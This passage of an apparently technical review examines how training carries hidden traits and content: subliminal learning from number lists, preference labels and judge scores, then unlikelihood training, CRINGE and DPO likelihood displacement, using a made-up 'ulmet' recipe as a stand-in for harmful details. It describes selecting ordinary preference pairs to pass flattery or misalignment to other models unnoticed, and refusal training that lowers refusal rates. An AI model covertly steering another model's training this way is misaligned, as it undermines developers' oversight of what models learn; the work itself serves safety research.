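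The effects were much smaller, however. Among the students that beat every control, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when the teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both respects. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged their general language ability. So transfer doesn't require a shared starting point, but sharing one makes the effect much larger when the student trains on number lists.

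Similarity between teacher and student seems to matter less when the training signal is richer. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Ordinary prose may also carry traits more widely than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City or Ronald Reagan passed between model families through normal-looking text. Harmful completions are prose, so experiments with number lists may understate how easily such completions carry traits from one family to another.

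### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter for that layer has 64,000. A higher rank gives the adapter more weights.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that traits passed most strongly from teacher to student at intermediate LoRA ranks. The effect was weak or absent at very low and very high ranks, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt. With no system prompt, it did so in 13%, not far above the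 original model's 9%.

*Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) disputes the first finding. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger ones. When Feng tuned the rate for each rank, low ranks acquired the trait from 10,000 examples. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed many more examples, up to a million in the largest runs. Forty passes through 10,000 lists helped less than two passes through 25,800 different ones.

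Tang and colleagues also transferred traits with full fine-tuning, so the effect isn't simply a product of LoRA. But the effect seems to need much less data with LoRA, and no one has shown that the sensitivity to prompts isn't real. A test under one prompt can easily miss a trait that appears under another.

Sampling a student's answers can also miss a trait. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never answered "cat" during the first thousand steps, even though the probability it assigned to the word was rising steadily.

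Sometimes the training data contains a trait that the student doesn't acquire. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that made a set of number lists most probable for an untrained model. In 18 of 20 attempts with Qwen, the prompt they recovered named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also worked on lists from Llama models whose students had shown almost no change. Those students began to pick up the trait when the researchers changed how they were trained, for example by adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt.

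### Preference pairs: passing on a trait by choosing

In the experiments described so far, the student imitated the teacher's text or its probabilities. A model can also pass on a trait just by choosing between texts, and one experiment of this kind comes close to showing how a rejected text affects the student.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had an ordinary Qwen model write five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the same model acted as the judge. The judge never wrote anything. The researchers measured how probable it found each list, once with a system prompt about loving cats and once with a neutral prompt:

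score = log-likelihood with the cat prompt − log-likelihood with the neutral prompt

The list with the highest score became the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest score the rejected answer. Suppose the cat prompt raises one list's log-likelihood from −42 to −40 and lowers another's from −41 to −42. Their scores are +2 and −1, so the first ranks higher.

The researchers then trained the first model on these pairs with DPO, which favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. They trained another version with the pairs reversed, so the lists with the highest cat scores were the rejected ones. They also trained a control model on pairs that a neutral judge had selected. All three models trained only on lists that the unbiased model had written.

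Each model answered 50 multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. The score was how often the model gave the target animal a higher probability than the control did. With no effect, the score should be around 50%.

| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, judge's order | 80% | 96% | 44% |
| DPO, reversed order | 2% | 4% | 28% |
| Imitating only the highest-scoring lists | 66% | 98% | 72% |
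| Imitating only the lowest-scoring lists | 28% | 22% | 18% |

For cats and lions, the judge's order increased the model's preference for the animal, and the reversed order reduced it. Pandas showed little effect under DPO. The reversed rows are the most relevant here because they show a model moving away from a trait when the texts that best fit that trait are rejected. This is the aversion the toy model predicts for penalized text.

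The rejected lists may not have caused the change, because each pair also had a chosen list from the opposite end of the scale, and the model could have learned from that one. In the last row, imitating the low-scoring lists was enough to reduce the preference somewhat. DPO reduced it much more for cats and lions, which suggests that the contrast with the rejected list matters. But DPO could use up to 30,000 examples, compared with 10,000 for imitation, and that could also explain the difference.

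The selection method was also unusually sensitive because it subtracted the neutral score, which removes nearly everything except the effect of the cat prompt. Ordinary judges don't do this. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a judge that read two lists and gave its choice as text, as judges normally do. When the bias was only in the system prompt, the results no longer followed the judge's order. For cats, the reversed version had the stronger preference on every question. A judge fine-tuned to favor the animal did somewhat better for lions and pandas, but still failed for cats.

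### Selecting from ordinary data

The lists in that experiment came from the student itself. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, by Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), introduced a way to pass on a trait using existing preference pairs. The method scores each pair by how much a trait prompt strengthens a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. If the chosen answer's log-likelihood is 2 higher than the rejected one's without the prompt and 5 higher with it, the pair scores 3. The researchers then train on the pairs with the highest scores, adjusted for length.

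Hu and colleagues applied this to a public collection of 740,000 pairs. They scored the pairs with a small model, OLMo-2-1B, prompted either to flatter users or to be evil. They kept 25,000 pairs for each trait and trained five models on them with DPO. Four of the five had no direct relation to the scoring model. Training on the selected pairs increased flattery or misaligned behaviour more than training on random pairs did.

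So a trait passed between unrelated models even though the biased model wrote none of the text and only affected which 3% of the pairs the students saw. This setup looks more like real safety training than number lists do, since developers often use models to filter or rank preference data. They wouldn't normally use a model given an evil prompt, but the model they use could have a milder bias that nobody has noticed.

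This kind of selection doesn't obviously pass on facts. MIT lecture notes on the underlying theory interpret subliminal effects as bringing out tendencies the student already has, rather than giving it new information. Every large language model has seen plenty of flattery, and a slight bias across thousands of examples can make a model more likely to flatter. A model couldn't easily learn from such a bias how much chestnut flour goes into an ulmet. If the rejected answers contain the quantity, the student might learn it from the text itself, but that would be a content leak, which would need a different test.

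One of Feng's experiments comes close to training on harmful negatives. Each pair had the cat-loving teacher's number list as the chosen answer and the ordinary model's list as the rejected one. With about 26,000 pairs the student barely changed, but with about 250,000 it acquired the preference for cats at every LoRA rank. None of these studies put the teacher's lists on the rejected side, which would show whether penalizing another model's text creates an aversion to its traits.

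### A judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, the student can learn from as little as a single number for each of its own attempts. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's hidden preference can pass to the student through those numbers.

The students were two small models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. Each student wrote eight lists of invented words or decimal numbers per prompt. The judge was usually the same base model as the student, either prompted or fine-tuned to favor one animal. It scored each list by the log-likelihood it assigned to that list. Training made lists that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and those below it less likely, so the low-scoring lists were negative examples that the student had written itself.

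Such training changes a model for many reasons unrelated to animals. Kim and Choi therefore ran each experiment twice from the same starting point, once with a judge that favoured, say, elephants and once with one that favoured tigers. They compared how far each student's preference between the two animals had moved after 80 steps.

The experiment covered 48 combinations of student, judge type, list type and pair of animals. Two were unusable because the student couldn't write valid lists often enough. In 17 of the other 46, the students' preferences moved towards their judges' animals by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of tests.

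The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7% between the two runs. The students' sampled answers changed in only two of the twelve combinations where the researchers checked them. Both changes were less than one percentage point and could be due to chance, given how many tests the researchers ran.

To find the cause, they split each score into a part the two judges shared and a part on which they differed. If one judge scores a list −40 and the other −42, the shared part is −41, and each judge's score differs from it by 1. Training both students on −41 removes the judges' disagreement but keeps everything else. In the two combinations where they tried this, the preference no longer transferred, but the students changed as much as before in other respects. The part that carried the preference made up only a few percent of the variation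 in the scores.

The signal was quite mundane. With invented words, judges favoured lists that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal's name in the prompt made the judge favour slightly larger or smaller ones. Replacing "love" with "hate" in the prompt left most of these number preferences in place, so the presence of an animal's name explained much of the effect. A judge can therefore pass on a trait that doesn't match its opinion.

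The student picked up the trait only when the lists its judge favoured also moved it towards that animal. As in the toy model, this depends on both the judge and the student. Judges from the other family had equally detectable preferences, but on different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 usable combinations. They also detected none with larger judges of 8 billion weights, including those from the student's own family. This is reassuring for a small model that learns from a stronger one's scores, although the experiments could have missed effects this small.

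The same method also passed on some less benign traits. A judge told to favor harsh answers made the Qwen student describe itself as harsher, even though the student wrote only invented words during training. Across twelve experiments with rudeness, harshness and persuasiveness, six ended with a clear shift, but two of those six shifts were in the opposite direction from the judge's preference. The choices implied by the students' probabilities moved by at most one percentage point.

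This matters for recipes such as NVIDIA's, where a reward model scores the released model's own attempts. The scores could pass on some of the reward model's dispositions, but they can only reward or penalise text the released model has written. If it never writes the right quantity of chestnut flour, no score can reward that quantity. The model could still reach it gradually if the scores rose as its guesses got closer.

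## Unlikelihood training: what penalising a token does to a model

In reinforcement learning, a judge scores text that the model wrote itself. Unlikelihood training can penalise any text, including another model's, one token at a time. Its loss is simple enough that we can calculate how strongly it pushes down the probability of each token in a harmful answer.

### From repeated words to contradictions

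Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced unlikelihood training in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. They trained an ordinary model on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia. Given the start of a list of languages in a song, it alternated between "Spanish" and "Italian" a few times and then wrote "Portuguese" over and over. When the model always chose its most probable next word, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

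Their remedy was an extra loss for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability:

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

A penalised token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds only 0.01. Training lowers the loss by lowering the probability of penalised tokens.

Welleck and colleagues used this loss in two ways. The token-level version runs alongside ordinary training. At each position in the training text, it penalises every word that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word:

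loss = −log p(correct word) − α × (sum of log(1 − p) over the earlier words)

Here α sets the weight of the penalty. The sequence-level version has the model continue a 50-word opening for 100 words, then penalises every word in a repeated four-word sequence. This version took only 1,500 updates, about half of which were ordinary training.

The table shows the share of repeated four-word sequences in text generated by always taking the most probable next word and by beam search, which keeps several partial continuations and looks for the most probable one overall. It also shows perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 25 corresponds to a typical token probability of 1/25.

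| Training | Repeats, most probable word | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The penalties removed most of the repetition and barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. Crowdworkers preferred continuations from the model trained with both penalties over the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons.

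The sequence-level penalty works on the model's own output. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the loss to text the model had not generated, which is closer to penalising a stronger model's harmful answers. They used sentence pairs that crowdworkers had helped to label as consistent, unrelated or contradictory. They trained a chatbot in the ordinary way on the consistent and unrelated pairs, and penalised every token of the second sentence in about 110,000 contradictory pairs.

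Before this training, the chatbot assigned contradictions a higher probability than unrelated remarks, with perplexities of 12.5 and 36.7. Contradictions often reuse words from the sentence they contradict, which probably made them easy to predict. Training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9, but that of unrelated remarks only to 39.4. The chatbot now gave an unrelated remark a higher probability than a contradiction in 78% of comparisons, up from 18%. In full conversations, the figure rose from about 37% to 70%. Perplexity on ordinary chat rose from 11.4 to 11.9.

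The penalty's effect also depended on context. The perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 after a speaker said they didn't like running, but fell from 26.2 to 3.1 after a speaker said they did. So the chatbot had learned to avoid the sentence only when it contradicted the speaker's earlier statement. Similarly, a model trained against harmful answers could learn to suppress them after some prompts and still produce them after others.

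### How hard each penalty pushes

Starling and Eraser used gradient ascent, which trains a model to lower log p instead of −log(1 − p). Both penalties make the token less probable, but they affect different tokens most strongly.

A network first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. If a is the logit of the penalised token and R is the total for all the other tokens, then

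p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + R)

When a increases slightly, p increases at the rate p × (1 − p). The chain rule then gives the rate at which each loss changes with a:

- Gradient ascent: the loss is log p, so the rate is (1/p) × p × (1 − p) = **1 − p**.
- Unlikelihood: the loss is −log(1 − p), so the rate is 1/(1 − p) × p × (1 − p) = **p**.

A training step lowers the penalised token's logit by the step size times the penalty's gradient with respect to that logit. When the model gives the token a probability of 0.5, this gradient is 0.5 for both gradient ascent and unlikelihood training. At a probability of 0.001, it is 0.999 for gradient ascent and 0.001 for unlikelihood training, about a thousand times smaller.

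The penalties also raise the logits of the other tokens. Gradient ascent raises each one in proportion to its own probability q. Welleck and colleagues derive in their appendix that unlikelihood raises each one in proportion to q × p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the penalised token and p/(1 − p) is its odds. Both losses depend on the network's weights only through p, so for a single token the two methods push every weight in the same direction, and the unlikelihood push is p/(1 − p) times as strong.

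Over a whole answer, however, they give very different weights to different tokens. Unlikelihood acts mainly on tokens the model already expects. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) proves that the total size of the push on all logits is twice the penalised probability, so it approaches zero as that probability does. The method in that paper can penalise only the 32 most probable next tokens.

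This helps explain a side experiment in which Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the words in the model's own continuations, without checking whether those words were repeats. Repetition still fell from 42.9% to 25.3%. A model stuck in a loop usually assigns its next word a high probability p, so a penalty proportional to p falls mostly on words in loops.

### Where the lost probability goes

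Suppose a weak model is predicting the amount of chestnut flour in an ulmet recipe, and its vocabulary has only the four tokens "50", "100", "200" and "40". The table shows their probabilities before and after one penalty with a step size of 1, which is much larger than a real training step. The first penalty is on "50", the most probable token. The other two are on "40", the correct amount, which the model gives a very low probability.

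| Token | Before | "50" penalised, either method | "40" penalised, gradient ascent | "40" penalised, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "50" | 50.0% | 31.9% | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| "100" | 30.0% | 42.5% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| "200" | 19.9% | 25.5% | 16.5% | 19.9% |
| "40" | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.025% | 0.10% |

Penalising "50" lowers its logit by 0.5 and raises the others by 0.3, 0.199 and 0.001. Most of the lost probability goes to "100", which was already the strongest alternative, and almost none goes to the correct answer, "40".

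Gradient ascent on "40", which had a probability of only 0.1%, raises the probability of "50" by six percentage points, nearly all of them from "100" and "200". The penalty raises the logit of "50" the most because "50" was already the most probable token. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where penalising improbable tokens makes a model's choices less varied. Preference training with DPO can also move probability to unintended outputs.

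Unlikelihood on "40" does practically nothing. The token's probability falls from 0.1000% to 0.0999%.

### Common words and informative ones

A harmful answer from a stronger model mixes words the weak model would have expected with details it wouldn't. In the phrase "40 grams of chestnut flour", a weak model might give the tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Gradient-ascent push | Unlikelihood push |
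|---|---|---|---|
| "40" | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| "grams" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| "of" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| "chestnut" | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| "flour" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The tokens "40" and "chestnut" contain the details of the recipe that the weak model didn't know. They get about 93% of the total push under gradient ascent but less than 1% under unlikelihood training, where nearly all of the push goes to ordinary words.

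Gradient ascent therefore makes those details stand out. Suppose the four-token vocabulary had a fifth token, "35", that was as improbable as "40". One gradient-ascent step on "40" would cut its probability to a quarter, while "35" would keep about two thirds of its probability. "35" would then be about 2.7 times as likely as "40", and about 22,000 times as likely after ten steps of that size. Someone who could compare the model's probabilities before and after training could find "40" by looking for tokens that had fallen much further than equally rare ones. That would be a content leak, even though the model had become less likely to write "40".

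Starling and Eraser could both have this problem in principle, because their thresholds apply to an answer's average loss. Training would push down hardest on an unfamiliar quantity in an otherwise predictable answer.

This argument is inferred from the formulas, and no experiment seems to have tested it on harmful answers, though one example from Li and colleagues fits it. A speaker says that working in real estate for 12 years took up a lot of their time, and the contradictory reply is almost identical but says fifteen years. Training raised the reply's perplexity from 3.1 to 17.6, which adds about 1.7 to the average loss per token, or about 31 over roughly 18 tokens. For the number alone to account for this, its probability would have to fall by a factor of more than a trillion, which is implausible because the penalty weakens as the probability falls. The added loss was probably spread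 over the ordinary words, although only the number was wrong.

The calculation also leaves out several things that could matter:

- **Tokens share weights.** A step that makes "grams" less probable changes weights that the network also uses to predict "40". When the model predicts "grams", the "40" before it is part of the input, so the update can also change how the network processes that number. A weak push on "40" itself doesn't guarantee that the model learns nothing about it.
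- **Details often recur.** By the second mention of chestnut flour, the model can copy the word from earlier in the recipe, so "chestnut" becomes probable and unlikelihood pushes hard on it. This may mostly teach the model not to copy, which was the method's original purpose.
- **Common words can carry information.** A recipe may depend on whether the eggs go in before or after the flour. A weak model might consider both words about equally likely, and unlikelihood would then push on the correct one with a strength of 0.5.
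- **Other parts of training intervene.** Developers usually combine the penalty with ordinary training on good answers, and common training algorithms rescale each weight's updates. A small push on a logit can therefore have a larger effect than the formula suggests.

Reinforcement learning resembles gradient ascent here because it normally multiplies the gradient of log p by a score, so a negative score on an improbable token produces a large update. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) argues that such tokens tend to dominate the updates. This matters less when the model writes its own answers, since it rarely samples very improbable tokens, while text from another source contains more of them.

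*ThinkTuning* (2025) adds guidance to some of a model's training attempts, so a low score penalises the guidance tokens too. Improbable tokens would get larger updates, so the method excludes them from the penalty to avoid lowering their probability unnecessarily. A developer who trains on a stronger model's harmful answers could do the same. This would remove the direct penalty on the most informative tokens, although they would still serve as context for the words that follow.

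### Side effects on ordinary language

A penalty that acts mainly on high-probability tokens can damage ordinary writing. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Negative Self-Distillation* when they trained models to avoid careless mathematical reasoning. They prompted a copy of the model to reason badly and tried to move the trained model away from what the copy would write. But bad reasoning also contains spaces, punctuation and ordinary grammar, and the penalty is strongest on those tokens. The unlikelihood loss grows without limit as a token's probability p approaches 1, although the size of its gradient with respect to that token's logit can't exceed 1.

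They changed the penalty to apply only to tokens that the careless prompt made more probable, in proportion to the increase. They also replaced the loss with 1/(2 − p), which can't exceed 1. Its gradient with respect to the token's logit is p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², which is largest at p = 2/3 and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With these changes, average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 to 7.5 points, depending on the model's size. The new penalty would have little effect on "of" in the recipe, but also little on "40".

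Some developers choose negative examples to suit the loss. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, penalised 50,000 wrong solutions to which the original model assigned especially high probability, because unlikelihood has the most effect on such errors. They also kept the penalty's weight small to avoid unstable training.

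### Can the wrong tokens gain?

In *Straight to the Gradient*, Lin, Han and Joty (2021) argue that the unlikelihood loss can make the *correct* next token less probable. They expect this when α = 1 and a penalised token has a probability above 0.5. Above that threshold, the size of the gradient on the correct token grows as that token becomes more probable, so they conclude that training would lower the correct token's probability to shrink the gradient.

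This argument looks wrong for the case they analyse. Training follows the direction of the gradient and doesn't minimise its size. Welleck and colleagues' derivation shows that, with one penalised token, a step always raises the correct token's logit, and raises it more when the penalised token is more probable.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, make two stronger criticisms. One is that the penalty raises irrelevant tokens, as it raised "100" and "200" in the four-token example. The other is that when the loss penalises several tokens at the same position, it can raise one of them. Suppose it penalises two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a third token has the remaining 0.3. The push on the second token is

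0.1 × (1 − 0.6/0.4) = −0.05

Because the gradient is negative, training raises the penalised token's logit. With a step size of 1, the token's probability grows from 10% to about 11%, even though the loss was meant to reduce it. This can easily happen in the token-level method, which penalises all the earlier tokens at once, but not when the loss penalises a harmful answer token by token, because then each position has only one penalised token.

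Penalising a token can make irrelevant tokens more likely. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older language model, with both of Welleck's penalties, they had to use a tenth of the learning rate they used for other methods. At the higher rate, the model's text broke down into strings of unrelated words, including "blind" several times in a row. Penalising a harmful answer on its own carries a similar risk, because the loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

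An alternative loss compares each unwanted token with the correct one and leaves the logits of all other tokens alone. It reduced repeated four-token sequences from 50.9% to 0.8%, compared with 14.4% for unlikelihood. But it requires knowing the correct next token, which a harmful answer doesn't include. For example, "40" in an ulmet recipe has no obvious correct replacement.

### The CRINGE loss

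Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, get around this by letting the model supply the alternative. At each position in a negative example, the method takes the model's most probable next tokens, leaves out the unwanted one and picks one of the rest at random, favouring the more probable ones. The loss then compares the two logits:

CRINGE loss = log(1 + e^(unwanted logit − alternative logit))

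Training lowers the unwanted token's logit and raises the alternative's by the same amount. The method can run in rounds. After the first round, the model writes new answers, a classifier labels them as good or bad, and training continues with the labelled answers added to the data. The negative examples are at first text the model didn't write, and later include its own answers.

In the safety test, the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter chatbot on labelled examples of safe and toxic replies, then used a classifier to judge its responses to toxic comments. They ran a similar test for contradictions.

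| Training | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated rounds | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The 99.9% somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the classifier that judged the replies had also labelled the model's answers between rounds. A separate toxicity detector also ranked the method highly. On open-ended conversations with human feedback, CRINGE scored only slightly better than unlikelihood (17.8 against 17.5 for overlap with good human replies). The repeated rounds also lowered CRINGE's score on topics that weren't in the training data.

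CRINGE is clearly better than unlikelihood at preventing toxic replies, but it has the same weakness with improbable details. It picks an alternative to the unwanted token, and its push against the unwanted token is that token's probability divided by the combined probability of the two. If the model gives "40" in the ulmet recipe a probability of 0.001 and the method picks "50", at 0.5, as the alternative, the push is 0.001/0.501, or about 0.002. This barely lowers the probability of "40", and the method directly raises the probability of "50", the model's own wrong guess.

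That is useful for withholding knowledge, since the model keeps giving the wrong amount. But the toxic replies in these tests were objectionable mainly for their tone, so the results are evidence about behaviour leaks, not content leaks.

### When few alternatives remain

A model can learn much more from a penalty when a question has only a few possible answers. If the eggs must go in either before or after the flour, learning that one answer is wrong settles the question. When the penalised text contains the correct answer, the model learns the wrong one, and anyone who knows about the penalty can reverse the model's answer to recover the correct one. Suppose the model gives "before" and "after" a probability of 50% each, and the harmful recipe has "before". One unlikelihood step with a step size of 1 reduces "before" to 27% and raises "after" to 73%.

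Work on negated facts shows how penalising one answer can move a model to that answer's nearest competitors. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks instead of continuing text. BERT often ignored the word "not". Its top answer was "Apple" both for who develops iOS and for who does *not*.

The researchers automatically negated Wikipedia sentences. Each negation example contained an original sentence, such as one saying that humans have a rational soul, followed by its negation with one word, usually the object, blanked out. The loss penalised the model for predicting "soul" in the blank. Other examples, without a contradiction, trained the model to keep its original predictions.

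After training, BERT's top answer to negated questions was the forbidden one 4% of the time, down from 9%, on average across four sets of questions. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. None of the test questions appeared in training, so the model had learned something general about negation.

For iOS, the probability of the forbidden answer "Apple" dropped from about 17% to 5%, and "Microsoft" and "Google", both already among BERT's top three answers, became the top two. For a question with no close competitors, removing the forbidden answer did not point to specific alternatives. BERT originally answered "Paris" when asked where the writer Charles Nodier did *not* die. After training, its top answers were "vain", "error" and "doubt", each with a probability of only 1–3%.

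BERT had already learned who develops iOS, so the penalty didn't teach it a new fact. The penalty worked when the model was also given the original sentence, which showed why the word was wrong. When the researchers left that sentence out and penalised the word in the negated sentence alone, the average error was about 8%, the same as for a control model trained without any penalty.

All these studies judged the trained models by their outputs, measuring how often they repeated themselves, which answer they gave a higher probability, or how a classifier rated their replies. None used further training to test whether a model could reproduce the penalised text, so they cannot rule out that a model learned the text but still gave it a low probability. Roger's password experiment tests this possibility directly, using text that appeared in a model's training only as a penalised example.

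## Preference training: where the probability of a rejected answer goes

Unlike a penalty on its own, preference training also shows a model what to write instead. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a simple alternative to training a reward model on human preferences and then running reinforcement learning against it. For one pair of answers, the loss is:

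loss = −log σ(β × (C − R))

C is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability from the starting model to the model in training, and R is the same change for the rejected answer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which a developer might set to 0.1, controls how far C must exceed R to bring the loss down.

The loss depends only on the difference between C and R. The made-up log-probabilities below show two very different training results with the same DPO loss.

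| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | C | R | C − R | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −50 | −60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Result A | −48 | −70 | +2 | −10 | 12 | 0.26 |
| Result B | −58 | −80 | −8 | −20 | 12 | 0.26 |

In result B, the chosen answer is about 3,000 times less probable than at the start. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so at least one other answer must have become more probable, and the loss does not depend on which answer that is. Such drops are common in practice, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers towards zero.

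DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with the same weight, β × σ(−β × (C − R)), where C and R are the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities since training began. The weight starts at 0.5β for every pair and shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.23β once C − R reaches 12. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model's language could degenerate. But the weight depends only on the gap that training has opened, so an ulmet recipe to which the model already gives a very low probability starts with the same weight as a familiar one. Within the recipe, the weight multiplies the gradient-ascent push on every token equally, so DPO, like gradient ascent, pushes hardest on unexpected details such as the 40 grams.

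### From "No" to "Yes"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen answers become less probable even though the loss goes down. This can be benign, for example if the probability moves to a rewording of the chosen answer. They call it catastrophic when the probability moves to something much worse, such as an answer with the opposite meaning.

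In their simplest experiment, the model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt with a preferred and a rejected word. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Training preferred | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
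|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes", other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "No", "Never", "Maybe", other spellings of "sure" |

The displacement was harmless when the two words had opposite meanings, but when they had similar meanings, much of the probability could go to a word that meant the opposite of both.

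The reason is that tokens don't have independent logits. The network summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and multiplies it by a separate list for each token to get that token's logit. Suppose each list has one number, which is 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training lowers the hidden state, because 1 − 2 is negative. Lowering it by 1 lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, and raises that of "Yes" by 1.

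| Token | Before | After one unit | After two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 85% | 68% | 24% |
| "Never" | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| "Yes" | 5% | 29% | 76% |

By DPO's measure, this is steady progress, since "No" goes from 8.5 times as likely as "Never" to about 63 times as likely. The same thing can happen in a real network, where the lists are thousands of numbers long. The subtraction cancels whatever "No" and "Never" have in common, and what remains may point towards "Yes".

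### Training a model to refuse, and getting the reverse

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals, and had each model write two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, they marked it as preferred over the harmful one. If both were of the same type, a reward model picked the preferred answer. They trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

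On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The researchers hadn't asked the models to be helpful as well, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another is much like training it to prefer "No" over "Never".

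To find the pairs responsible, the researchers derived a similarity score from their theory, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden states at every position in the chosen answer, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The first product reflects how much training against the rejected answer also lowers the chosen answer's probability, and the second reflects how much training toward the chosen answer raises that probability. A higher score predicts more displacement. For example, if S⁺ is (3, 1) and S⁻ is (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If S⁻ is instead (−1, 3), the score is 0 − 10 = −10.

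The researchers tested this on ordinary preference data by training models on sets of 512 pairs with low, middling or high scores. The chosen answers' probability fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in sets with low scores. The number of edits separating the two answers, a measure suggested by earlier work, didn't predict displacement.

The score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so the refusal experiments used a version adjusted for length. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping all the pairs and adding ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results to keeping 5%, but beyond that refusal rates fell again.

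Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers tended to score high, while pairs with one of each tended to score low. Training on either of the high-scoring types alone lowered refusal rates. The researchers also trained on answers written by a range of other models and labelled by people, which caused no displacement and made the chosen answers more probable. So text from other models doesn't cause displacement by itself, and a refusal paired with a stronger model's harmful answer is probably one of the safer combinations. Ranking a very harmful answer below a mildly harmful one is riskier.

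### The squeezing effect

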